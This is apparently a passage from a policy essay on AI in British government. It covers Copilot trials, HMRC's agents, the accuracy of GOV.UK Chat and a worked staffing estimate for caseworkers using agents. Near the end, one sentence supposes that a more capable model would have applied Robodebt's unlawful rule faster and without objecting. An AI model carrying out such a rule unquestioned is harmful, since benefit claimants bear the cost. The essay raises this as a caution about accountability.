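Supporters of AI in government can fairly object that these trials are out of date. They tested chat assistants, mostly from 2024, while the agents of 2026 can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Government Digital Service left Copilot's agents out of its results because Microsoft introduced them partway through the trial. Some of the failures in the business department's tests, such as inaccurate slides and spreadsheets, are the kind that better models fix. A well-equipped official could therefore probably save more than 12 or 26 minutes a day now.

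There is little evidence that agents already complete public-sector work. *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (Horton, 2026) reports that HMRC was still preparing to switch on its agents in April 2026. HMRC's head of AI said the department had already delivered £8 billion through established tools, but that figure does not come from agents. The AI Security Institute plans to run its work tasks with agents and minimal human input, which would give the first controlled British comparison.

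In May 2026 the British government launched GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses official guidance to answer questions, as part of a plan to reduce calls to government helplines. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and that many of those that fail cover only part of the question. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found the chatbot helpful for pointing people to the right page but had doubts about its accuracy, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Someone who gets a partial answer may still phone the helpline, so the number of calls will measure savings better than the number of chats.

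Agents could change both the size of a time saving and how easily a manager can turn it into cash. In a hypothetical team of 20 caseworkers who spend an hour on each case, a chat assistant that saves each of them ten minutes frees only short, scattered periods. If an agent prepared the whole case and an official spent only 15 minutes checking it, five people could do the work of 20.

Correcting mistakes and working with old IT still take time. If one case in 50 contains a mistake that takes five hours to correct, that adds an average of six minutes per case. If staff also have to retype the result into an old system, that might add another ten. Each case would then take 31 minutes, and the department would need 11 people instead of five. It would still save nine posts, far more than any Copilot trial suggests, but well below the 15 in a projection that ignored mistakes and old IT.

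Better models can reduce most of these costs because they make fewer mistakes, and agents can operate an old system through its screens or help engineers replace it. Governments still have to decide who may see a claimant's records, who answers for a wrong decision, and whether to cut the nine posts or have the team take on more cases. A more capable model would also have applied Robodebt's rule faster and without raising an objection, unless someone had asked it whether the rule was lawful and acted on the answer.

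Officials' estimates of the time they save do not become more reliable as models improve. But agents make it easier to do without these estimates, because a department can record when each case started and finished, how long the official spent checking it and whether the decision was later overturned. HMRC has already allocated Copilot licences at random. It could do the same with its agents and compare the finished cases instead of relying on officials' opinions.
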